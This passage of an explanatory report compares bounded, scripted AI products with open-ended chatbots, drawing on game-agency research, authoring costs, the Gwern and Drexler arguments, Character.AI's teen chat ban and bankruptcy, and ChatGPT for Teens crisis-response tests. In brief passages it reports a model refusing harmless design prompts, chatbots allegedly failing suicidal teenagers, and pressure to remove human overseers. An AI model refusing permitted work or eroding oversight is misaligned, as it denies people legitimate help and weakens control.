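The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is smaller than it looks, and part of it probably comes from how the two groups scored answers. Nguyen and colleagues marked a correct answer wrong if software couldn't extract it from the output, which favours blocking. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers. The first method is reasonable because a game can't use a reply it can't parse, but only the second isolates the effect on reasoning. The proof also doesn't cover restrictions on the reasoning itself. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", most improved, but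 one lost 6.6% on competition mathematics.

Small models, which a publisher might want to run cheaply or on a child's tablet, have more trouble working within a required format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that keeping to a format can take up a substantial part of a small model's capacity, and warns of outputs with a "wrong answer, valid schema". *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained decoding made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school mathematics problems and produced fewer usable correct answers than a carefully optimised prompt.

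The mystery app could sensibly let the model reason in a hidden draft before filling in the form. If the dialogue field accepts only approved sentences, the form controls the words as well as the events. The form also needs an option for the help screen. Without one, a model that recognises a child's disclosure would still have to choose an event from the mystery, just as GPT-2 had to answer "13".

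## What users lose and how agency is measured

The missing option was obvious when GPT-2 had to answer "13". It is hard to say what a player with three buttons has lost if she wants nothing beyond them. Whether fewer options mean less agency depends partly on what agency is, and people who study games disagree about that.

### Rival accounts of agency

Many game designers treat agency as freedom to act. Steve Gaynor, for example, has called the player "an agent of chaos" and argued that a game should let her do whatever a person in that place could logically do. On this view, every option a publisher removes reduces the player's agency.

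Freedom to act is also the easiest kind of agency to compute. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) measures it as the share of a player's proposed actions that the software accepts, as Clerc and colleagues did. Suppose a player of the school mystery types 20 commands and the app carries out 15 of them. Her acceptance rate is 75%. If the publisher replaces the text box with buttons and she taps ten, the rate rises to 100% even though she can do far less, because the measure doesn't count the actions the publisher removed. The paper acknowledges that the measure also leaves out how the player feels and whether her choices affect the story.

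In *Commitment to Meaning*, Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum (2009) object to treating agency as freedom, because every wall and character in a game limits the player. They cite the designer Chris Crawford's remark that Microsoft Word is already the ultimate interactive storytelling software.

Academic discussions more often start from Janet Murray's 1997 definition of agency, which Mateas drew on, as the "satisfying power to take meaningful action" and see the results of one's choices. Murray distinguishes agency from activity. In a board game of chance, players spin dials and move pieces, but they don't choose the moves, and the effects are unrelated to their intentions. Chess players have far more agency. By this definition, a short menu can give a player plenty of agency if the choices matter to her and she can see what they did.

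*Agency Reconsidered* (Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and colleagues, 2009) argues against defining agency by the player's experience alone. In its example, a viewer holds a controller while watching a recording, and the recorded player happens to do everything she wants at the moment she presses the button. She would feel in control but have no effect. In the paper's account, agency arises when the actions a player wants to take are among those she can take, and a working model in the software supports them.

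One account compares Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, with the city-building game *SimCity*. Eliza plays a therapist and lets people type anything, but it mostly rearranges their sentences, and the illusion breaks once it garbles one. *SimCity* leaves out much of what real planners do, such as combining homes and shops in one development. But it contains a working simulation of a city, so players gradually learn what their actions do and can then act on purpose. According to this account, players lose little from narrowing if the designer also guides what they want. *Arknights* (2026), an essay on player agency, similarly argues that constraints need not weaken agency as long as players can understand how actions lead to outcomes.

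Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum define agency as commitment to meaning. A player has it when she expresses an intention and the game responds fittingly, even if she had no alternative. Their main example is a scene in *Metal Gear Solid 4* in which the hero crawls down a tunnel full of deadly microwaves while the player rapidly presses a single button to keep him moving. He can't die as long as she presses it every few seconds, so most of her effort changes nothing. Yet many players have written about crying during the scene. Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum count pressing the button as agency because a player who keeps doing it has committed herself to finishing the mission. Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues would presumably call most of this agency an illusion.

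Having options doesn't guarantee agency in this sense either. In *Mass Effect*, players pick a short summary of a line and the hero speaks the full version. One player chose an option that seemed likely to mildly provoke a cult leader, but the hero shot him dead.

### Can feedback replace real choices?

The dispute matters in practice because writing branches takes much more work than acknowledging a choice. In *Achieving the Illusion of Agency* (2012), Fendt, Harrison and colleagues tested whether acknowledgement is enough. They wrote a text adventure about a monster hunter looking for a stolen crown, with six two-way choices, and made three versions of it.

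- In the branching version, two of the six choices led to different events, and later passages referred back to them.
- In the feedback version, no choice changed the events, but the text described each one as soon as the player made it. Someone who took the crossbow read about oiling its gears.
- In the minimal version, everyone read the same line, such as "You grab your weapon and head out."

After one playthrough, players rated their agreement with five statements about agency. The researchers compared 52 players of the branching version with 54 of the feedback version and 44 of the minimal one. The comparison excludes another 27 people who played the branching version but took a path that the linear versions didn't contain. The table gives p-values, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the versions made no difference.

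| Statement, shortened | Branching against feedback | Branching against minimal | Feedback against minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| My actions were meaningful | 0.141 | 0.015 | 0.160 |
| My actions were important to the story's progress | 0.223 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| I could see the results of my actions | 0.123 | 0.011 | 0.108 |
| Other choices would have changed the story | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.153 |
| I controlled what I wanted to control | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.254 |

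At the usual threshold of 0.05, the branching version scored significantly higher than the minimal version on every statement, but significantly higher than the feedback version on only one. Fendt and colleagues conclude that feedback preserves most of the player's sense of agency.

That is too generous, because failing to find a difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equal. By the same test, the feedback version was mostly indistinguishable from the minimal one, which the researchers had expected it to beat. It probably falls somewhere between the other two, but groups of about 50 are too small to show where.

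The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 62% of the branching group and 13% of the feedback group. The researchers compared only players who had followed the same path, so everyone read much the same plot, and nobody could see the paths they hadn't taken. The gap in ratings therefore probably came from the wording, such as the later references to earlier choices, or from differences between the groups. The experiment provides little evidence about stories that branch deeply or that people play twice.

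In every version, some choices felt more significant to players than others. Players rated deciding where to search higher than picking a weapon. *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices* (Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues, 2014) followed this up with 88 players and a new adventure. Nine judges first assessed whether the two options in each choice differed in time, place, goal or characters. They decided that nursing a wounded guard differed from chasing the intruder, but that taking a spellbook did not differ from taking a gun. Players generally reported more agency when the judges had found the options different.

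The statistics are weaker than they look, because the researchers chose the exact ranking to test after seeing the ratings. Still, the idea is plausible and would help a publisher who has to cut options. A choice between confronting the coach and telling the head teacher probably adds much more to the player's sense of agency than a choice between searching the boiler room with a torch and searching it with a phone light.

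### Interviews with players

Interviews can show why people felt as they did, which ratings don't. Milam, Seif El-Nasr and Wakkary, in *A Study of Interactive Narrative from User's perspective*, interviewed 11 students from a game design course before and after they played *Façade*, in sessions of about an hour. Beforehand, nine were interested in being able to type whatever they wanted. Afterwards, ten said they had lost control of the story or that it had never been theirs, and seven couldn't work out how they were supposed to influence it. One student compared typing to having a weapon without knowing how to use it.

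Several players had sensible plans that the software couldn't use. One wanted to make tea with Grace in the kitchen to get her away from Trip. Another tried to take off his shoes at the door. Four found the pacing a problem, partly because the conversation moved on while they were typing. But one player felt more immersed once he "just accepted" that the quarrel would escalate.

A text box accepts far more inputs than any menu, yet most of these players felt powerless. This fits Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues' view of agency better than the view of agency as freedom. The evidence is limited because the study had only 11 students and no menu version for comparison.

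Steven Dow's research, which Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues describe, compared versions of *Façade*. In one, players walked around a real set while a headset showed them the characters, Grace and Trip. These players felt much more present than players at a desktop computer, but they expected more of the characters and found it harder to adjust to what the software could handle. Dow concluded that greater realism can reduce agency. Players also found typing easier than speaking, because a keyboard didn't lead them to expect an ordinary conversation.

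A current language model would understand the plan to make tea, but the plan would still achieve nothing unless time alone with Grace could change the quarrel. In *Elsewise* (2026), authors who had made stories with language models doubted that free typing gave players much real agency. One pointed out that a player could carry on endlessly without advancing the plot.

Broader interviews suggest that no single feature determines how free people feel. In *Naked and on Fire* (Carstensdottir, Kleinman and colleagues, 2021), 28 players rated games they had played recently as low, medium or high in agency and explained why, discussing more than five games each on average. The researchers sorted the explanations into 17 categories, including choices, endings, emotional investment, social investment, customisation and genre conventions. Participants differed in which of these they valued.

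The interviewers defined agency only for people who didn't know the word or asked, so some of the variation in the ratings may come from different ideas of what agency meant. Even so, a publisher shouldn't assume that removing the text box would affect every child equally, since some might miss it badly and others might never have used it.

### Structure and freedom in the same game

Two studies at the University of Kentucky found that people rated well-structured stories as more free, although one might expect an author's control to reduce a player's freedom. In *Structure, Agency, and Intent* (2024), Siler and Ware had pairs of students play a text game. One student played an adventurer fetching a potion for a sick grandmother. The other, the game master, controlled the other characters and could make some of the adventurer's actions fail. At the end, both gave star ratings for how much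 the events felt like a story and how much their own choices mattered.

Across 22 sessions with 18 people, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.72 for players and 0.83 for game masters, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Siler and Ware noticed that people often gave both questions the same number of stars and suspected that some were rating the story as a whole.

In 2025, Fisher, Siler and Ware repeated the exercise with a richer game about a stolen crown, in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*. They replaced the star ratings with full statements that people agreed or disagreed with. In 30 sessions with 25 students, the correlations were 0.85 for players and 0.86 for game masters. Careless use of the stars therefore can't be the whole explanation, though someone who enjoys a session may still rate everything highly.

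All players within each study had the same basic set of actions, so neither study tested the effect of narrowing that set. A rating for structure also measures how coherent the story seemed, and a story can be coherent without being tightly controlled.

Comparing partners' ratings is a better way to check for a conflict between author and player. The game master's rating for structure was almost uncorrelated with the player's rating for agency (0.10 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2025). But with 30 sessions, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so this comparison could have missed a moderate conflict.

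Siler and Ware also checked whether players felt less free when the game master blocked more of their actions. They found no reliable link, and the correlation ran in the opposite direction. In the later study, one player reported a positive sense of agency after the game master allowed only one move. Within individual sessions, however, Fisher and colleagues noticed that ratings sometimes fell after the game master rejected a player's action or locked up the adventurer, though they often recovered quickly once the player had another way forward.

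### A saving or a deception

If a larger experiment confirmed that acknowledging choices preserves the feeling of agency, the publisher could cut the 31-page mystery to 11 pages in a fixed order, with a sentence or two acknowledging each of the 30 options. The editor would know almost exactly what every child had read, so the coach's lift and his secret could no longer combine by accident. If players felt just as free, they would lose very little, because the experience is most of what they came for, and narrowing their options would take less from them than it seems to.

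A less comfortable reading is that players would feel free because they believed something false. In the experiment by Fendt and colleagues, players of the branching version agreed more than players of the feedback version that other choices would have changed the story. For players of the feedback version, that belief was largely mistaken. A designer who improved the feedback until the gap closed would raise the agency score by misleading players more effectively.

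How much harm a false sense of agency does depends on how people act on it. A player who wrongly thinks she could have found the cup sooner loses little, at least until she plays again, and the argument that players consent to hidden steering also applies to her. But suppose a housing office's chatbot asks a tenant why she missed her rent, thanks her for each detail, and passes on only the date and the amount. If she believes her explanation counted, she may not write the letter that would have made a difference.

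The publisher could acknowledge choices honestly by telling players at the start that the ending is fixed. Fendt and colleagues didn't test whether players still feel agency after such a warning. They presented their game as a choose-your-own-adventure, and they point out that this leads people to expect that choices matter.

It is also unclear how easily designers can influence players without making them feel less free. Roberts and colleagues added persuasive statements to a story to steer players towards a particular action. According to Tanenbaum and Tanenbaum, players who received them reported no less agency than the others. Carstensdottir and colleagues, however, write that players in research by Roberts's group felt more in control without the influence.

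### When the menu has nothing for the user

These studies measure how free people feel in a story, but users of an assistant can also lose help they need. For example, the customer-service chatbot can only point to the last order, the password settings or the payment settings. A customer who wants to redirect a parcel that is on its way to her old flat may find the chatbot clear, responsive and easy to control, and still lose the parcel. Another customer might feel little control over an assistant that solves his problem before he has finished explaining it, and still be happy.

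Game designers can mostly avoid this problem because they supply both the player's goal and the means of reaching it. Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues describe the designer's task as enticing players towards desires that the game can satisfy. The school mystery makes a player want to find a cup and then gives her people to question. The woman with the parcel already has her own goal, and an assistant can't make her want a new password instead. So the finding that a small action space can feel free doesn't show that a narrow assistant is as useful as an open one.

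Average ratings can hide such failures. Suppose a menu covers the needs of 97% of a company's 10,000 daily customers, who rate it 4.5 out of 5, while the other 3% rate it 1. The average is still about 4.4, but 300 people a day leave without help. A random sample of 54 customers would include one or two of them, and a study in which every participant acts out the same scenario would probably include none.

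The utility figures for software agents have a similar gap, because researchers write the benchmark tasks in advance. A developer can learn more by collecting people's requests before building the menu, then checking which ones the menu can't handle and what would happen to the people who made them. The seriousness of a request matters as well as its frequency, because a child's disclosure to the caretaker would barely affect an average even though it is the message that most needs a good response.

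Some lessons from games probably do carry over. The *Façade* interviews suggest that an interface shouldn't imply that the software can do more than it can. An assistant with three actions should show three buttons, or say plainly what it can't do. The Kentucky sessions suggest giving people another way forward when the system blocks them. For a customer, that usually means a staff member with the authority to do things the menu doesn't offer.

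*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on AI in games, concludes that freedom in dialogue is useful when it helps players understand what they are doing and accomplish it. It also suggests controlled comparisons of task-focused help and open-ended dialogue within the same game. These would separate the effect of the dialogue format from that of the story, which the studies of *Façade* could not do. But the players' goals would still come from the game, so the results wouldn't show how often a narrow assistant fails people with their own needs.

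## What authors and developers pay

A narrow product can only meet needs that somebody foresaw and prepared for, and the preparation can take years. Writing the content of *Façade*, an interactive drama with sessions of about 20 minutes, took about three person-years, in addition to the work of building its software (Mateas and Stern, *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture*, 2005). The whole project took five years (Mateas and Stern, *Writing Façade*, 2008).

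The content consists of about 2,500 exchanges between Grace and Trip, each one to five lines long. At 1,800 working hours a year, each exchange took a little over two hours of work, which comes to 270 hours for every minute of a session. Most exchanges needed three to five versions to suit the level of tension and which of the couple the player had sided with. Many also needed alternative wordings so that the characters would sound fresh on a second visit. A player sees at most a quarter of the content in one session.

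Few people could do this work. *Michael Mateas talk on Facade* (2008), Andrew Plotkin's notes on a lecture by Mateas, reports that Mateas and Stern tried working with a playwright, who never learned to write dialogue that fitted the software. Mateas estimated that a second game using the same technology would take a year and a half, still too long for designers to learn quickly from each other's work. Plotkin, who writes text adventures, mentions that three of his own small games took him a month each.

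### Keeping the writing manageable

Authors limit the work mainly by letting branches rejoin, which is why the school mystery needs only 31 pages. The software can track what the player did earlier so that the rejoined pages reflect it. For example, it might record that she has met the caretaker and add a sentence about him to a later page. This takes much less work than writing a second page, but a page with three such optional sentences has eight versions, and a careful editor has to read them all.

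*Façade* uses topics that don't depend on each other. Grace and Trip can quarrel about their holiday in Italy before or after they quarrel about the decorating, so the designers didn't have to write a separate continuation for each order. But the order also hardly matters to the player. Mateas and Stern say that thousands of sequences are possible but few differ meaningfully. With limited time, they chose to make the characters respond well from moment to moment, and gave the player far less influence over the plot than they had hoped.

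The developers wanted to give players immediate, specific reactions, but they estimated that they did so only about 25% of the time. About 10% of the time, players got little or no reaction. The developers sometimes limited responses on purpose to keep the drama moving, but more often they hadn't written enough of them.

### Authorial leverage

A drama manager is supposed to let an author achieve more with the same effort. In *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*, Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009) define authorial leverage as the power a tool gives an author to create a good interactive experience that meets her goals, relative to how complicated the tool is to use. To measure it, they asked what she would have to write by hand to get the same result.

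Game designers traditionally write rules that trigger an action when certain facts are true. In the school mystery, one rule might be "if the player has met the caretaker and doesn't have the keys, the caretaker mentions the boiler room." Chen and colleagues worked out the equivalent rules for *EMPath*, the 25-room dungeon game, in four steps.

1. They ran the drama manager through 2,500 simulated stories and recorded about 22,000 of its decisions.
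2. They described the situation at each decision with yes-or-no facts, such as whether an event had happened and which of two events came first.
3. A learning program found a tree of yes-or-no tests that reproduced the decisions. Each route through the tree amounts to one hand-written rule.
4. They let trees of different sizes run the game in the manager's place and compared the scores of the resulting stories.

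A tree with 17 nodes (tests and actions) did only slightly better than having no manager. The tree that best matched the manager had 70 nodes, for a game with ten plot points. The researchers then expanded the game by eight plot points and 29 manager actions. With the drama manager, an author describes each addition in a few lines. The entry for a sword, for instance, gives its quest, its place on the map and the events that should make the player want it. The researchers concluded that an author using hand-written rules would have to make hundreds of edits.

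They also checked that the manager wasn't limiting everyone to the same few stories. In 50,000 simulated runs, the tree that best matched the manager produced more than 6,000 different sequences of events. The smallest tree produced more than 14,000, but smaller trees also gave worse stories.

This is good evidence that the manager's behaviour would be tedious to copy by hand, but weaker evidence that the manager saves an author time, because no author took part. The researchers inferred the number of edits from the growth of the trees, and a designer might get equally good stories from a dozen rules that work differently. The comparison also leaves out the work of choosing a scoring formula. Nelson and Mateas's first formula gave too little weight to the player's choices.

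Leverage also has a safety drawback, because one badly chosen weight can affect decisions throughout a story. An editor could at least read a 70-node tree test by test, but some of the learned trees tried to cause events that had already happened, or blocked an essential event and never made it possible again.

### The rising price of coverage

Coverage is the share of users' requests for which an author has prepared a suitable response. Authors usually think of the common requests first, so each further percentage point takes more work than the last.

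An example with invented numbers shows how steep the rise can be. Suppose players ask the caretaker 100,000 different kinds of question. The second most common kind comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. An author who answers the n most common kinds then covers this share of all the questions asked:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000).

If each answer takes 15 minutes to write, the costs are as follows.

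| Answers written | Questions covered | Total writing time | Time per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 10 hours | 17 minutes |
| 400 | 54% | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| 4,000 | 73% | 1,000 hours | 47 hours |
| 40,000 | 92% | 10,000 hours | 473 hours |

After the first 40 answers, the author has to write ten times as many to gain another 19 percentage points. The gains may shrink faster or more slowly with real questions, but a developer adding tools and rules to a restricted agent also faces diminishing returns.

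Rare requests can be the most serious. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a single message disclosing abuse, and each session has 40 messages. Disclosures then make up one message in 40,000 and rank at about number 3,300 on the list of requests by frequency. An author who worked strictly in that order would need more than 800 hours to reach them.

Authors and developers should first cover the requests where a bad answer would do most harm, even if those requests are rare. For the rest, providing a fallback takes far less work than covering every request. *Façade* has generic lines for changing the subject when the player types something confusing. A shop's chatbot can pass the customer to a member of staff, but the company has to pay the staff.

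### What language models save

A language model can draft the 4,000 answers, and an editor can read them all in less than a week. Writing them by hand would take about six months.

The drafts are often good. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on 20 kinds of design task, from dialogue trees to complete playable stories. Claude Sonnet 5 rated most of the results on a scale of 1 to 5, using several sets of instructions that imitate professional designers. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 4.01, with 4.52 for dialogue trees and 3.60 for complete works. The rater did not see the models' names, but it may still have favoured the style of other Claude models, which took the top four places.

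The models were weaker at giving players choices that matter. For one task, they planned a story in which a flamingo and a turtle help a lonely child, and every route led to some kind of happy ending. All four versions of the rater flagged how little influence the player had. A children's publisher might accept the happy endings, but the player would have little reason to choose carefully.

The models' safety filters also blocked some authors' requests. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless design prompts because it classified them as dangerous cyber content, and an image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Authors can therefore lose time to restrictions meant for open-ended assistants even when writing for a format with a fixed script.

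If a model writes the story during play, the author has no complete list of branches to read. *Elsewise* presents a tool for this situation. The author describes the world and characters and writes rules in ordinary language, such as "if the goose attacks, the duckling gets angry". A language model then runs the story, and simulated players of different types play it.

The author then chooses something to track, such as how brave the duckling is. A model labels each turn of each playthrough, and the tool groups turns that have the same label at the same point in the story. The result looks like a map of a branching story, but the branches come from what the simulated players did. In the paper's worked example, an author wants to teach children that courage is rewarded. She sees from the map that the duckling can also end up happy by moving to another pond, so she adds a rule that it has to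 stay.

The author starts with a nearly unlimited story and has to discover each possibility before she can remove it. In ordinary branching fiction, she would start with an empty story and add pages.

Twelve people tried the tool and a simpler version that let them test the story only by playing it themselves. They saw an average of 54 rounds of play with the full tool and 17 with the simpler one. Their median rating of how well they could anticipate players' stories was 6 out of 7 with the full tool, compared with 3.5. Their sense of control was also higher, at 6 compared with 4, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study measured their confidence, and no human players tested whether it was justified.

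### Do AI-written branches count as reviewed?

If the software can show only branches that an editor has read and approved before release, the editor can make the same guarantee about 600 pages whether a novelist or a language model wrote them.

Reading a sample supports a much weaker claim. Simulated playthroughs in the *Elsewise* study lasted five rounds, so the average participant saw about 11 playthroughs, spread over several drafts. Even if all 11 came from the final draft and none contained anything harmful, the author could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in four playthroughs would contain something harmful. One participant said that unexpected events were mostly outliers and didn't affect their confidence. That is reasonable for a storyteller, but a children's publisher has to worry most about the outliers.

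Software can also review the branches. Koenitz and colleagues built an automatic player that tries to finish each generated game and reports whether it got stuck. Their AI fact-checker flagged a story set in Istanbul in 1560 for putting a barracks in the wrong part of the city. But a Thai reviewer found that a history of Thailand the AI raters had assessed falsely assumed that women faced military conscription. It also left out important political events, which a reader would need to know Thai history to notice. AI review can find many faults cheaply, but it makes errors, and a publisher would have to measure the error rate for the particular faults it cares about.

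Human reviewers also make mistakes, and approval fatigue may lead them to make more when the drafts are good. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that the more people trust a system, the less they check its answers. The publisher could test for this by hiding 50 unsuitable replies among the drafts. If the editor approved five of them, the publisher would know its promise about the approved text needed more work.

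### The pressure to widen

Suppose the publisher finishes its 31-page mystery and a rival releases one whose caretaker can discuss anything. The publisher might add a text box, then generated dialogue, then an assistant that can look things up. Each addition would attract some customers but remove part of the original guarantee.

Gwern argues that this pressure is general, comparing "tool AIs", which only provide answers for people to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves. Agents have an economic advantage because people want results more than advice, just as a driver would rather be at her destination than have directions to it.

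People also slow a system down. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a task takes, and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

When human oversight accounts for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As the AI improves, a company gains more by removing the overseer.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more than one that studies whatever it receives. The Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience to learn when to hold back, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

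That last argument concerns only the best result a system can achieve. Adding actions can't lower that, but it can make a worse result possible, and a guarantee has to limit the worst result. Much of the freedom Gwern describes is internal, such as choosing which part of an input to examine or how long to compute. AlphaGo needed only simulated games to improve. A publisher could likewise let its software search a million possible stories but allow it to show a child only 31 approved pages. The argument from intelligence therefore gives the publisher little reason to let the software show the child more, but the economic argument still applies.

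Drexler (2019) makes the opposing case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposing "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. One service develops new services, so the collection can become as capable as any general agent. On this view, the best way to build broad abilities is to combine focused ones, and a single all-purpose agent offers no compelling extra value. A translation system, for example, might become better than any person and draw on very broad knowledge, yet still only translate. Drexler also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions over to AI.

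Two services that are each safe alone can still leak a file when combined, so somebody has to check every new connection. This checking offsets some of the work saved by combining services to cover more tasks.

Recent products support parts of both arguments. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. General-purpose agents that edit files and run commands are now ordinary products. At least for software work, this counts against Drexler's claim that such agents offer no compelling value.

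The benchmark by Koenitz and colleagues is a small example of both patterns. In the previous version, the researchers pasted prompts into chat windows and dragged images across by hand. The new version runs by itself once somebody has set up a test, and they built it with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. This is what Gwern would predict. But the researchers still supervised the agent and checked its work when it claimed to have finished. They compare this to working with a "brilliant but not always trustworthy programmer". The platform looks much like Drexler's proposal, with separate models to write the stories, rate the text and judge the music. The generated games run in a sandbox with no network access.

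A broad agent may do well at building a narrow product. A programmer can test and correct the agent's work before anyone uses it, but nobody can take back what a caretaker has just said to a child. A company can also narrow a product after selling a broad one, as Character.AI did when it moved towards guided stories for its under-18 users.

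## Bounded and open-ended chatbots compared in use

Character.AI built its business on open-ended chat with characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose access to this chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit them to two hours a day before the ban and lower the limit in stages. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users. Teenagers got a guided format called Stories instead.

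OpenAI took the opposite approach with ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, which keeps the open text box and adds filters, alerts and parental settings. Mental health chatbots provide a second comparison, because researchers have run randomised trials of both scripted and generative ones.

### Why Character.AI ended open chat for teenagers

One family had sued the company after a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots took his own life. Another family alleged that their daughter had told a chatbot she felt suicidal, and that it neither pointed her towards help nor reported what she said.

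In its announcement, Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, some about the content teenagers might encounter and others about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The second concern is the better argument for ending chat altogether, because a better filter would not address it. A teenager who talks to the same character for four hours every night may become dependent on it even if none of the messages should have been blocked.

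Critics doubted that the company could enforce the limit. Megan Garcia, the first plaintiff to sue Character.AI after her son's suicide, said its plan for checking ages was meaningless unless it explained how the checks would work (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). A thirteen-year-old who passes as an adult can still use open-ended chat.

### What Stories fixed and what it left open

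To start a story in Character.ai's Stories format, the user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one. The AI then guides the narrative, stopping often for the user to make a choice (Engadget, *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*).

TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes its reviewer's trial of a ready-made story about a vampire princess who works in a magical café. The story moved through fixed waypoints, each with three options, and he couldn't talk freely to the characters. He found this a bit restrictive and suggested that teenagers might want something between open chat and a choice of three options.

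| Part of a story | How open it was |
|---|---|
| Characters | Two or three, picked by the user |
| Genre | Picked by the user |
| Premise | Free text, a generated premise or a ready-made template |
| Actions during the story | A short list of options |
| Narrative | Guided by AI |

Stories therefore limited what the user could do much more than what the system could produce. When a teenager writes the premise and a model continues it, the result isn't strictly author-bounded, because no human author has fixed the possible events in advance. The earlier designs also had a model write the text, but within a plot written by a person. A ready-made template could come closer to being author-bounded, depending on how much of it a person wrote and checked.

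The premise also lets the user communicate far more than the buttons do. Ten three-way choices convey about 16 bits. By a common estimate, English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a 200-character premise conveys about 200 bits. Limiting free text to the premise helps safety, because the company can check one message before the story starts instead of hundreds during a chat. But a child could still use the premise to describe a girl whose father hits her, and the software might turn it into an illustrated adventure.

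Character.AI also said that Stories wouldn't reuse sensitive content from old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). That limit is sensible because a teenager could pick the same characters as before. YPulse reported that safety advocates remained unconvinced by the new format.

Neither Character.AI nor outside researchers appear to have published any data on the effects of the change, such as how much time teenagers spent on Stories, whether they felt better or worse without chat, or how many moved to other chatbots. The age limit would make a good study possible, because researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who would be similar except that only the older group could chat. The researchers would have to account for teenagers who lied about their age and follow people who left the app.

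### Books and the trouble with faithful endings

In April 2026, Character.AI launched Books, which lets users take the role of a character in a classic novel or play. Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Launches Interactive Books Platform for Classic Literature* lists more than 20 titles at launch, all from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works. One mode follows the original plot while taking the user's choices into account, and another lets the user depart from the plot.

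The plot-following mode keeps to events that human authors wrote, unlike a story built on a teenager's premise. But those authors weren't writing for a children's app. *Romeo and Juliet* was among the first titles, and a version that followed it faithfully would end with two teenagers killing themselves. A school can teach the play with a teacher in the room, but a teenager playing Juliet alone at midnight does so without that guidance, and the mode that departs from the plot might well be safer then.

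It isn't clear whether people under 18 could use Books, so its launch doesn't show how the company treated teenagers after the ban.

### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. In its filing, the company attributed the bankruptcy to causes other than the narrowing of its product. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company told the court its high costs, together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash to continue in its existing form.

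The figures, from a declaration by the chief executive that the news site 404 Media reported, show how large the gap was.

| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Highest revenue in any month, all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Character.ai's computing costs alone exceeded its best monthly revenue in all three periods, including 2024, when teenagers could still chat freely. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

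The ban could have worsened the company's finances by driving away paying users and people who saw advertisements. It could also have reduced the cost of running chats. No published figure separates these effects, so the bankruptcy is not evidence of whether teenagers will accept a bounded format. The bankruptcy does show one financial advantage of the fully scripted format. The publisher of the 31-page mystery pays its author once, and each further reader costs almost nothing, while a company that generates text pays for every reply.

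On 2 December, the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, in cash and other consideration, for its consumer platform. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The chief executive said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner was committed to maintaining the company's safety standards. The sale still needed a court hearing, and state regulators were pushing back, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The regulators have reason to care about the terms because the age limit began as a company policy, which a new owner could reverse.

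### Open chat with filters

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger protections around topics such as self-harm and eating disorders, alerts to parents in some high-risk situations, and reminders to take breaks. It also said ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

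Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested these promises and published the results in October 2026 as *ChatGPT for Teens*. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. These included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

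| Replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

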